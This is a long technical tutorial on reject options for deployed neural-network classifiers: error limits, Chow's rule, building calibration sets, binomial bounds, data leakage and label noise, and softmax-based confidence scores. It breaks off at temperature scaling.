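# Uncertainty quantification for deployed neural networks: reject-option thresholds, distance to training data and calibration sets

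## What a reject option does and how to state the error limit

A reject option is a rule that lets a prediction system withhold an answer. It is also called abstention or selective classification. A skin-lesion classifier with a reject option might label most photographs "benign" or "malignant" and pass the rest to a dermatologist. C. K. Chow worked out the basic theory in papers published in 1957 and 1970, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019). The idea has found new use with neural networks because a trained network returns an answer for every input, even a blurred photograph of a mole or a picture of a shoe. The people who run such a network in a clinic or a bank usually did not train it and cannot retrain it, but they can add a reject option.

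The rule needs a score and a threshold. The score is a number for each input that ranks predictions by how trustworthy they are, and the system rejects any prediction that scores below the threshold. Before choosing either, the user must set the error limit, which is how many mistakes they will tolerate among the predictions the system accepts. A limit such as "at most 5% errors" can mean several things, which lead to very different systems.

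### From an input to a softmax value

A classifier maps each input to one of a fixed list of classes. In a neural network, successive layers turn the input into vectors of numbers, and the vector at an inner layer is the network's embedding of that input. The final layer turns the last embedding, $h$, into one number per class. These numbers are the logits, which Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, writes as $z = W^T h + b$, with $W$ and $b$ fixed in training. The softmax function then rescales the logits of all $C$ classes so that they are positive and add up to 1:

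$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{z_c}}$$

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give softmax values of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The network predicts the class with the largest value, here 0.936. This value is called the maximum softmax probability and is the standard baseline score for rejection.

Setting up a reject option involves three separate sets of labelled examples. The developer fits the network's weights on the training set. The user sets thresholds or adjusts scores on a calibration set, which must stay out of training because a network usually does better on examples it has already fitted. A test set shows how the finished system performs. It must stay out of both earlier steps, since a threshold chosen for its results on the calibration set will tend to look slightly too good there.

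### Why a high softmax value proves little

A network's softmax values can be read as probabilities only if they are calibrated, meaning that predictions made at 90% are right about 90% of the time. Often the values are too high or too low. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs in a thousand classes, and found that older networks tended to be overconfident and newer ones underconfident. The newer ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly, but its confidence and accuracy differed by 9.4 percentage points on average. The older Vision Transformer had 81.8% accuracy and a gap of 3.8 points. When the same researchers adapted networks to skin-lesion images and then corrupted the images, calibration error rose together with classification error, including in ConvNeXt. The direction and size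 of the miscalibration therefore depend on the data, and a user has to measure them.

A score that is uniformly too high or too low can still rank predictions correctly, which is all a threshold needs. Incorrect ranking is a worse problem because a threshold can't separate mistakes from correct predictions if they have similar scores. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) write in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* that the main concern about the maximum softmax probability is that it can be high for both mistakes and correct predictions.

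A network can be highly confident about inputs unlike anything in its training set. Softmax divides 100% among the listed classes, so a network trained to classify images as benign or malignant must split 100% between those two classes even for a picture of a shoe. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that the split can be far from even for a large family of networks that use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If an input is multiplied by a growing factor, it eventually enters a region that extends to infinity and stays there. From then on, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the factor. With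 two classes, a gap of 1 gives a top softmax value of 73%. Making the input ten times larger raises the gap to 10 and the top value to 99.995%.

Temperature scaling, a common calibration method that divides all logits by a constant, only moves this problem to larger inputs. Dividing by 5 shrinks the gap of 10 to 2 and lowers the top value to 88%, but an input five times larger brings back the 99.995%. Hein and colleagues concluded that a reject option acting on the softmax output does not catch these inputs either. Their theorem assumes unbounded inputs, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixels have a fixed range. It is best read as a proof that the softmax construction does not force confidence down on strange inputs. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), adds a class to which the network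 provably assigns its confidence far from the training data. This requires changing the network, which a downstream user usually cannot do.

### Ambiguity in the data and gaps in the model's knowledge

Errors are likely both when the boundary between classes is blurred and when an input is unlike the training data, but the two cases call for different remedies. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity arises when examples of different classes look the same in the available features. For example, some early melanomas look like harmless moles in a photograph, and training on more photographs will not change that. The survey also counts it as ambiguity when a model is too simple for the true boundary. Novelty arises when an input differs too much from the training examples,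 for instance because the camera is new or the sensor has broken.

Uncertainty from randomness in the data is usually called aleatoric, and uncertainty from lack of knowledge about how the data arise is called epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both, describes aleatoric uncertainty as what someone with perfect knowledge of the distribution would still face, and epistemic uncertainty as what should shrink with more training data. It adds that measuring an extra feature can reduce even the "irreducible" aleatoric kind. For the melanoma, that feature could be a biopsy result.

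The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty helps in deciding what to do with a rejected case, but splitting a network's uncertainty into two numbers is less reliable. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, cites experiments in which estimates of aleatoric uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic estimates did, and epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among human labellers about as well as aleatoric ones. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) call the common usage incoherent because researchers use the two terms for more than two distinct quantities. They propose starting from the decision to be made and measuring uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. If every error counts the same, that loss is the probability that the top class is wrong.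 A reject option needs this probability, or at least a good ranking of cases by it, whatever the source of the uncertainty. Novel inputs still deserve separate attention because a network's own estimate of this probability is least trustworthy there.

### What the user has access to

The score a user can compute depends on what the supplier of the model hands over. Hendrickx and colleagues sort confidence scores by whether they draw on bare predicted labels, on soft predictions such as probabilities, or on internal properties of the model. They judge that the first kind works with nearly any model but probably gives up accuracy, while scores built on a model's own properties are likely more effective and harder to carry over to another model. For a network in use, the levels look roughly like this:

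| The user has | Methods this allows | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted labels only | Agreement among several models, or among predictions for slightly altered copies of an input; a separate filter that screens inputs | Any grading of a single prediction |
| Class probabilities too | Maximum softmax probability and other output scores; calibration of the probabilities | A measure of distance from known data |
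| Embeddings too | Distance to the embeddings of labelled cases that the user holds | Knowledge of where the training data lie |
| Training data too | Distance to the nearest training examples, and a check on whether the model classified those correctly | Influence on how the network learned |

At every level of access to the model, the user needs a labelled calibration set. If the model returns only labels, the user can rotate or mirror a photograph, classify each version and treat disagreement as a warning. A filter in front of the model learns from a collection of normal inputs and needs no access to the model, so it cannot learn from the model's mistakes. At the other end of the table, Schmaltz's method compares each new input with the training set, so the training data must stay available for as long as the system runs.

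*Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes post-training processing, which builds the rejection rule on a finished network, from end-to-end training, which trains the network and the rejection rule together. A downstream user can only use post-training processing. Dietterich's lecture slides, *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, read the early results as favouring joint training, because training can then focus on the cases the network will keep. A broader comparison by Pugnana and colleagues, covering 18 methods on 44 datasets, does not support this. It found no clear winner and no statistically significant difference between most of the methods. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) offers an explanation, based on its own work on language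 models and earlier work on classifiers, that joint training can produce a better classifier without producing a better rejection rule. If that is right, a downstream user's rejection rule is only slightly worse for being built on a finished network.

### Coverage and selective error

Two numbers describe what a reject option does. Coverage is the share of inputs whose predictions the system accepts. Selective error is the error rate among accepted predictions only. Write $g(x)=1$ if the system accepts the prediction for input $x$ and $g(x)=0$ if it rejects it, $f(x)$ for the predicted class and $y$ for the true one. Then

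$$\text{coverage} = P(g(x)=1), \qquad \text{selective error} = P(f(x) \neq y \mid g(x)=1).$$

If a clinic submits 1,000 photographs, and the system accepts 800 and gets 10 of those wrong, coverage is 80% and selective error is 10/800, or 1.25%. Neither number means much alone. For example, a system may have a selective error of zero because it accepts only a few easy photographs.

"Coverage" has another meaning in conformal prediction, a family of methods that return a set of possible labels instead of one. There it means the probability that the set contains the true label, which we call label coverage. High label coverage does not imply a low selective error, because sets with a single label can omit the true label more often than sets in general.

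### Chow's rule

Where the user can put a price on errors and on reviews, the best rule follows in a few lines. Let a correct answer cost nothing, a wrong answer cost $c_e$ and a human review cost $c_r$. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the prediction for input $x$ is wrong. Accepting the prediction costs $r(x) \cdot c_e$ on average, and rejecting it costs $c_r$. Rejection is cheaper exactly when

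$$r(x) > \frac{c_r}{c_e}.$$

Under Chow's rule, the system should reject an input whenever the probability of error exceeds the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs 1 and an error costs 20, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. The derivation assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer errs in 2% of cases, the cost of a review rises to 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.4, and the threshold rises to 7%. With two classes, the more likely class is wrong at most half the time, so the system should never reject if a review costs more than half as much as an error.

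Some errors are worse than others. Suppose that missing a malignant lesion has a loss of 50, a false alarm 5 and a review 1, and let $p$ be the probability of malignancy. Calling the lesion benign then has an expected loss of $50p$, and calling it malignant has an expected loss of $5(1-p)$. Review has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is between 2% and 80%. This asymmetry is appropriate because sending a patient home should require much more certainty than ordering further tests.

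Chow's rule depends on $r(x)$, which nobody observes. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that the rule loses its justification when confidence scores are estimated from data, as they always are with a neural network. Applied to raw softmax values, the rule rejects every prediction with a top value below 95%. For an underconfident network like ConvNeXt on ImageNet, that would send many good predictions to review. Calibration partly fixes this. With a calibrated score, the rule is the best of those that use only that score, though two inputs with the same score may still have very different chances of error.

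### Three ways to state the goal

It is often hard to measure the losses from errors and rejections on one scale, as with a delayed diagnosis and an hour of a specialist's time. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) point to applications where the two losses have different physical units. The alternatives to minimising expected loss are to fix an error limit α and maximise coverage, or to fix coverage and minimise selective error. Franc and colleagues proved that all three goals lead to the same form of rule, with only the position of the cut-off differing: accept when $r(x)$ is below the cut-off, reject when it is above, and if many inputs fall exactly on it, accept a random share of them.

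It can differ a lot. Suppose 600 of 1,000 inputs have an error probability of 1%, 200 have 4%, 100 have 10% and 100 have 30%, and the penalties are still 1 and 20.

| Accepted, safest first | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 520 |
| 800 | 80% | 14 | 1.75% | 480 |
| 900 | 90% | 24 | 2.7% | 580 |
| 984 | 98.4% | 49.2 | 5.0% | 1,000 |
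| 1,000 | 100% | 54 | 5.4% | 1,080 |

Chow's rule with its 5% cut-off accepts the 800 safest inputs and gives the lowest total loss. Maximizing coverage under a 5% error limit accepts 984 inputs, including 84 with a 30% chance of being wrong, and more than doubles the loss. Chow's rule applies the 5% to each case, while the error limit applies it to the average over accepted cases, so many easy predictions can offset a few bad ones. Franc and colleagues show that, in general, the optimal cut-off for a single case under an error limit lies at or above that limit. The two readings are easy to mix up. Dietterich's slides, for example, pair a target accuracy of 1 − ε with the rule "reject if the top probability is below 1 − ε". That rule meets the target, but in the example above it rejects 200 inputs when rejecting 16 would be enough.

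The choice of goal depends on what is scarce. Setting prices on errors and rejections suits a business that pays for both. Fixed coverage suits a clinic whose specialists can look at 200 photographs a week at most. It is also the easiest to set up, because the threshold for 80% coverage is the 20th percentile of the scores on a calibration set, which needs no labels. But fixed coverage does not limit the error rate, and if next month's cases are harder, the system will still accept every case whose score passes the threshold. An error limit suits anyone who has to vouch for the answers. Because a threshold chosen on a finite calibration set can exceed the limit by chance, a user who states an error limit α should also state a failure probability δ, the allowed chance that calibration yields such a threshold.

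### Which accuracy the limit applies to

Suppose the clinic's system accepts 800 of 1,000 photographs, with these results:

| | Called benign | Called malignant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly benign | 780 | 0 | 780 |
| Truly malignant | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 790 | 10 | 800 |

Overall accuracy is 790/800, or 98.75%. Prediction-conditional accuracy, the accuracy among accepted cases that the model assigned to a given class, is 780/790 or 98.7% for "benign" and 100% for "malignant". All three figures meet an error limit of 2%. Class-conditional accuracy, the accuracy among accepted cases that truly belong to a given class, is 100% for benign lesions but only 50% for malignant ones, so the system labels half of the accepted malignant lesions benign.

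The example requires only a rare class. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, point out that when one class is rare, a small overall error does not guarantee a small error within each class. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, extend this point to prediction-conditional limits, noting that reliable predictions for both labels do not ensure low error within both true classes.

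A patient with a "benign" report wants to know the prediction-conditional accuracy, which is how often such reports are right. Whoever runs the screening programme wants to know how many cancers are missed, which follows from the class-conditional accuracy. Prediction-conditional accuracy also depends on the mix of patients. Suppose 200 of the 800 accepted cases are malignant instead of 20, and the network treats each class as before. Then 700 patients receive a "benign" report and 100 of those reports are wrong, so the accuracy of "benign" calls falls from 98.7% to 85.7%. Class-conditional accuracy stays at 100% for benign lesions and 50% for malignant ones.

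Class-conditional error also depends on whether the denominator includes rejected cases. Suppose 80 of the 200 rejected photographs show malignant lesions, which makes 100 malignant lesions in all, and the system called 10 of them benign. Kalan and colleagues divide by all members of the class and don't count a rejection as an error, which gives 10/100, or 10%. Rava and Gang divide by the accepted members only, which gives 10/20, or 50%. They argue that the first measure can mislead, since a rule may make few errors in a class simply because it rarely decides any case from it. Their measure fits the sense of class-conditional accuracy used here. The first measure is still informative where a specialist actually examines every rejected case, because it then gives the share of all cancers that the system itself missed.

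A system that has to answer every time may be unable to meet an error limit for each class. Rava and Gang illustrate this with COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, using a limit of 25% per class. With a standard method that labels everyone, the average error was below the limit for one class but well above it for the other. With a rule that could abstain, both errors were typically below 25%. Methods for meeting such per-class limits use a separate threshold for each class.

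### The population behind the limit

Every threshold depends on future cases resembling the calibration set. More precisely, the calibration and future cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Informally, nobody could tell from the cases themselves which set each came from. Independent random draws from one population satisfy this condition. The guarantee in *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of error limits for image classifiers, requires such draws. It also requires the user to fix the model, the scores and the candidate thresholds before looking at any calibration labels, which is easier to overlook. A user who tries ten scores on the calibration set and keeps the best-looking one, without correcting for the search, violates this second condition.

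Schmaltz notes that real data often violate exchangeability, in ways that are hard to foresee. A typical violation is a group missing from the calibration set, such as a new hospital or a new type of machine. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured the effect on simulated data with six groups. When they split all the data at random into calibration and test cases, thresholds designed to exceed the error limit in at most 10% of trials exceeded it in at most 1%. When they changed only the split, calibrating on three groups and testing on the other three, the same methods exceeded the limit in 9% to 30% of trials.

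Even where exchangeability holds, a limit on overall selective error applies only to an average. Zhou and Wang also tested a detector of AI-generated images under an error limit of 20%. With a single threshold for all images, the share of accepted fakes that passed as real was between 0% and 2% for two of the image generators and between 23% and 30% for two others. The limit would fail for a user whose incoming fakes came mostly from the latter two, even though the calibration was correct for the mixture as a whole.

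## Building a calibration set large and representative enough

The calibration set represents the cases the system will handle in use. The user runs the trained network on these labelled examples, records each prediction's score and whether it was correct, and uses these results to set the threshold.

Training examples are too easy to use for calibration. The network in *ShiftGuard*, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, ended training with a loss of 0.0068, about what it would get by assigning the correct class a probability of 99.3% on every image. On 1,000 images kept out of training, its average confidence was 98.1% but its accuracy was 92.4%. A threshold chosen using the training images would accept nearly everything, because the network makes almost no mistakes on them.

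The test set has to be saved for the final check, which a threshold can easily fail. In simulations by Zhou and Wang, a threshold chosen to keep the observed error on 200 cases at or below 5% exceeded that limit on fresh data in 49% to 73% of trials.

### Collecting and splitting the cases

1. Define the population of use, for example every photograph that the clinic's three cameras will send to the system next year. It includes the blurred ones and the occasional shoe. A shoe has no correct label, so any accepted prediction for it counts as an error.
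2. Draw a random sample from that population, or take every case from a recent period. Cases that happen to have labels already are a poor substitute, since doctors mostly biopsy the moles that worry them.
3. Label the sample by a better method than the network's, such as biopsy or two independent experts, and don't show the labellers the network's predictions.
4. Split by patient, site, device or date, never by row.
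5. Freeze the set, along with the model version, the score and the candidate thresholds, before comparing any prediction with its label. *ShiftGuard* stores cryptographic hashes of its model and settings, so that anyone can check later that they did not change.

The calibration set has to match the deployment data in both its images and its class frequencies. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that label coverage fell below its target on tissue images from a new source, and that recalibrating on 1,000 of the new images restored it to the target.

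Errors in medical datasets most often occur when the data are split. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, Li and Oluwadare (2026) split 3,064 brain-scan slices from 233 patients in two ways and trained four networks on each split. One split kept each patient's slices together, and the other distributed slices at random. The random split raised accuracy, averaged over the tumour classes, by 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points. For one network, ResNet50, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3.2 points with the patient split and 0.3 points with the random one. Someone calibrating on the random split would have thought ResNet50's softmax values were almost perfectly calibrated.

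The two splits also differ in which images the networks were trained on, and Li and Oluwadare could not separate the effect of patient identity from that of shared anatomy or scanner settings. They searched for duplicate images and found no exact copies, so removing duplicates would not have fixed the problem. Earlier work found larger effects. In a study cited by *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026), randomly splitting brain slices inflated test accuracy by 29% to 55% across four datasets. The fault is also common in public data. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) traced 201 test images from one brain-tumour collection to their patients, and 192 of those images had another slice from the same patient in the training split.

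The data should be split by whatever will be new in deployment. That means splitting by patient if the system will be used on new patients at a known hospital, and holding out whole hospitals if it will be used at new ones. A split by date mimics deployment well, but *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) points out that it can leave the same patient on both sides, so the user should also check for patient overlap.

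The calibration set needs to be as separate from the training data as the test set is. *Robust Quantum Dots Charge Autotuning Using Neural Network Uncertainty* (2024) cut measurement maps of electronic devices into small patches and tested the network on a map excluded from training. But the patches used to tune the confidence threshold came from the same maps as the training patches, so the threshold was probably tuned on easier data than the test map.

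### The error rate that a count of errors supports

Suppose the user fixes one threshold in advance, and the system accepts $m$ calibration cases and gets $k$ of them wrong. The observed selective error is $k/m$, but the true one may be higher. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the error rate $U$ at which a result this good, with $k$ errors or fewer, would have a probability of only δ:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{m}{i} U^i (1-U)^{m-i} = \delta.$$

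The solution, $U$, is the $1-\delta$ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $m-k$, which a spreadsheet computes as BETA.INV(1−δ, k+1, m−k). If δ is 5% and the cases are drawn independently from the population on which the network will be used, $U$ is at least as high as the true error rate in at least 95% of calibration sets.

With no errors the formula shrinks to $(1-U)^m = \delta$, so supporting an error limit α takes

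$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

accepted cases. For α = 1% and δ = 5%, that is 2.996/0.01005 = 298.1, or 299 cases. If 3 of 500 accepted cases are wrong, the observed error is 0.6%, but $U$ is about 1.5%, and the result does not support a 1% limit. The table gives the number of accepted cases needed at 95% confidence.

| Errors among accepted cases | Limit 10% | Limit 5% | Limit 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
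| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |

The upper bound's margin above the observed rate shrinks slowly as the number of cases grows. For an observed rate of 10% at 90% confidence, *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives an upper bound of 17.8% with 50 cases, 15.0% with 100 and 13.3% with 200.

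The choice of bound greatly affects how many cases are needed at low error limits. According to Zhou and Wang, Hoeffding's inequality, a more general bound that many papers use, needs $\ln(1/\delta)/(2\alpha^2)$ error-free cases. For the 1% limit above, that is 14,979 instead of 299.

All these numbers are for a single threshold. Choosing among several on the same data requires more cases. For a 10% error limit at 90% confidence, *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) requires 51 error-free cases to choose among 20 thresholds, whereas one fixed threshold would require 22.

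### Labelling budgets and rare classes

Only accepted cases count towards the 299. At 60% coverage, the user has to label about 500 cases to get 299 accepted ones. Limits for a single class require far more labelled cases. If 2% of photographs show malignant lesions, a random sample must contain about 15,000 photographs (299/0.02) to include 299 malignant ones. If the system accepts only half of the malignant cases, the sample must contain about 30,000.

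Class-conditional accuracy does not depend on the mix of classes, so the user can save work by taking 600 malignant cases straight from the pathology archive, provided they resemble the malignant lesions the system will be used on.

Prediction-conditional accuracy does depend on the mix, so an enriched sample has to be weighted back to the natural frequencies. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, and survey statisticians measure the loss by Kish's effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of case $i$. If 500 malignant and 500 benign photographs represent a population with 2% malignant lesions, the weights are 0.04 and 1.96, and the effective sample size is about 520 instead of 1,000. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) treats this number as a rule of thumb. The exact binomial bound no longer applies to weighted cases.

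Before paying for thousands of labels, it makes sense to label a small pilot sample and check that the target accuracy is achievable at the desired coverage. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses an upper bound: if a model is right on a share $p$ of all cases and the system accepts a share $c$, the accuracy among accepted cases cannot exceed $p/c$. Eight small language models ranked the correct diagnosis first in at most 4.6% of patients with ultra-rare diseases, so at 10% coverage their accuracy could not exceed 46%, whatever confidence score or calibration set was used.

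### How thresholds improve with more data

When a calibration set is small, the threshold depends heavily on which cases are in it. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) calibrated a tissue classifier many times, aiming for 90% label coverage. With 10 cases per calibration set, 19% of the sets gave coverage below 85%. With 200 cases, none did. The standard conformal guarantee held throughout because it is an average over all possible calibration sets, so a hospital that calibrates only once can still fall short of the target.

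Thresholds set to accept a fixed share of cases vary in the same way. If the threshold is the 20th percentile of the calibration scores, true coverage varies around 80%, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points for 100 independent cases and 1.3 for 1,000.

Small calibration sets also make uncorrected thresholds too lenient on average. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) set a threshold meant to catch 90% of unsupported citations. With 25 cases, the plain percentile caught 84.8%, while the percentile with the conformal small-sample correction caught 92.2%. With 200 cases, they caught 89.6% and 90.1%, respectively.

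When the procedure has to guarantee an error limit, a small calibration set mainly reduces coverage. *ShiftGuard* required a selective error of at most 5% at 95% confidence, with softmax entropy as the score. The system could accept 71% of test images after calibration on 250 images, 81% after 500 and 85% after 1,000. These figures come from one network on one dataset, but such diminishing gains are typical, since the bound approaches the observed error as the set grows.

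A small calibration set may not yield a usable threshold. Balaji used 67 to 158 calibration problems per model to judge whether language models had solved mathematics problems correctly. With a 5% limit, fewer than 0.1% of the solutions were accepted on average, whichever score he used.

His simulations also showed that when the procedure rarely returns a threshold, the ones it does return can be unreliable. Across all calibration draws, it returned a threshold that broke the error limit at most 0.3% of the time, within the allowed 10%. But in the worst setting it returned a threshold in only 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those thresholds broke the limit. If a set is so small that only a lucky draw can pass, passing is weak evidence that the threshold meets the limit. Most of these failures were mild, with a median error 4% to 12% above the limit in relative terms. Before collecting labels, a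 user can check for this problem by simulating how often a set of the planned size would yield a threshold.

### Why 1,000 rows can be worth far fewer

The binomial bound assumes independent cases. In the extreme case, a calibration set with 10 near-identical copies of each of 100 images behaves like a set of 100 images, as *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) shows for label coverage.

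Several photographs of one patient lie between copies and independent cases. For clusters of $m$ cases, Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, shows that $n$ rows fix a percentile threshold about as precisely as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent rows. Here ρ measures how strongly cases from the same cluster tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. Survey statisticians have long used the same factor for error rates, with ρ as the correlation between errors. If 1,000 photographs come five to a patient and ρ is 0.5, they are worth 333.

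The value of ρ depends on the threshold, so a dataset has no single effective size. Noonan repeatedly sampled whole documents from a text collection, drawing about 1,000 sentences each time. Such a sample was equivalent to 217 independent sentences for a threshold at the median score and 621 for one at the 95th percentile. The correlation between the scores themselves cannot be used in place of ρ. In one of Noonan's constructed examples, that correlation is zero, but clustering still raises the variance by 44%.

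Noonan warns that putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into a formula for independent cases does not give a valid guarantee. The simplest safe approach is to keep one randomly chosen case per patient, as Balaji did with one solution per mathematics problem. Suppose the system makes no errors on 300 photographs of 60 patients. Treating the photographs as independent gives an upper bound of 1.0% on the error rate, while keeping one photograph per patient gives 4.9%. Resampling whole patients with replacement can show how much the error rate varies, but not in this example, because every resample would contain zero errors.

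Pooling the calibration and test cases and splitting them at random makes the two halves exchangeable by construction, so it cannot show whether the original calibration cases resembled the later ones. Noonan describes a system for finding names in text that had a label coverage target of 95%. When its developers split the pooled cases at random 200 times, label coverage averaged 95.0%, but on the original test set it was 90.6%.

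Repeated use also makes a calibration set less reliable. If 20 unsuitable thresholds each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A user can correct for comparisons planned in advance. In *ShiftGuard*, predictions were wrong for 15 of 846 accepted calibration images, which would give an upper bound on the error rate of about 2.7% for a single fixed threshold. Because the study compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and set size, it had to use a bound of 4.0%. After months of informal tuning, nobody knows how many comparisons to correct for, so the user needs new cases.

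Even a large calibration set may contain few cases like the current one. If 12 of 1,000 accepted cases come from a new camera and the network gets all 12 right, the upper bound on its error rate for that camera is still 22%.

### Wrong labels

Random labelling mistakes make an accurate network look worse than it is. With two classes, a true error rate $e$ and a share $\eta$ of labels flipped at random, the observed error rate is $e(1-\eta) + (1-e)\eta$. If 5% of the labels are flipped, a network that is wrong on 1% of accepted cases appears to be wrong on 5.9%. It would fail a 5% limit, and raising the threshold would not help, because even the most confident predictions include cases with flipped labels. A selective error that stops falling as the threshold rises is a symptom of this problem.

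Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because the network can learn them. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 pages of a standard benchmark for sorting documents and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. A model that always gave the true category would therefore score about 89.5%, but the best reported score is 98.8%. If the test pages have the same share of wrong labels, the top model must reproduce nearly nine in ten of them. When a threshold is calibrated on such labels, these mistakes count as correct answers.

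Experts who recheck only the cases where the network and the label disagree will miss every case where both give the same wrong answer, so they also need to relabel a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

### Overlap with the vendor's training data

A user who buys a network often cannot find out what it was trained on. If the vendor trained it on some of the calibration cases, the threshold will be too lenient. Suppose the network is wrong on 7% of new cases, but 30% of the accepted calibration cases were in its training data and it gets all of those right. The observed error is then 4.9%, which seems to meet a 5% limit.

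Overlap with the training data shows up as unusually high confidence in the recorded answer. According to *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026), a language model trained on test questions gives inflated probabilities to the correct choices, and in free text it may reproduce the reference answer almost word for word. But high confidence alone is weak evidence of overlap. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) examined tests that compare a model's scores with the median of a group of models. Such tests can flag an uncontaminated model merely because it is more confident than the others on easy questions.

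Public benchmarks are the riskiest source of calibration data. Larson and Leach found a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set for 35.2% of the test pages in their benchmark, and a vendor may have trained on the whole collection. Cases recorded after the vendor finished training, or cases that never left the user's institution, are safer. As a rough check, the user can compare the model's accuracy and confidence on these cases with those on older public cases of the same kind. If both are clearly lower on the new cases, the vendor may have trained on the old ones, or the population may have changed. Either way, the user should calibrate on the new cases.

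## Choosing a confidence score from the model's own output

Once the calibration set exists, the user needs a score to rank the predictions. The scores that need the least computation use only the logits or class probabilities that the network already produces.

### Five scores from a single run

The table gives five common scores for the earlier example, which has logits of 4, 1 and 0, and for a second input whose logits are each 4 higher.

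| Score | Formula | Logits 4, 1, 0 | Logits 8, 5, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $\max_i p_i$ | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Margin | largest $p_i$ minus second largest | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Maximum logit | $\max_i z_i$ | 4 | 8 |
| Energy | $-\ln \sum_i e^{z_i}$ | −4.07 | −8.07 |

High entropy and high energy mean low confidence, so the user must reverse their signs before rejecting predictions that score below a threshold. Some work, including *ShiftGuard*, orients all scores the other way, so a high value means a likely error.

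The two inputs have identical softmax values because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The maximum logit and the energy also depend on the overall level of the logits. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested the maximum logit because earlier work had argued that softmax cancels out information useful for recognising unfamiliar classes.

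With two classes, the maximum softmax probability, the margin and the entropy always rank inputs in the same order. With more classes they can disagree. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives the example of one image with probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 and another with 0.55, 0.23 and 0.22. The first image has the higher top probability, but the second has the larger margin (0.32 against 0.21). The first also has the lower entropy (0.72 against 1.00), so entropy ranks the two images in the same order as the top probability. If the probabilities were exactly right, the chance of an error would be 1 minus the top probability, so another score computed from them, such as the margin or the entropy, can predict errors better only when the probabilities are wrong.

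Rounding can make the maximum softmax probability a worse confidence score. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, a top class whose logit leads the others by more than about 17 gets a probability of exactly 1, so all such predictions tie. Jaeger and colleagues found that this happened to 82% of an accurate Vision Transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. The chance that a correct prediction scored higher than a wrong one was 85.9% with 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit numbers. They recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before the softmax. A user who gets only rounded probabilities from a vendor has the same problem and can't fix it.

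### Temperature scaling, dropout and ensembles

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_c e^{z_c/T}}$$

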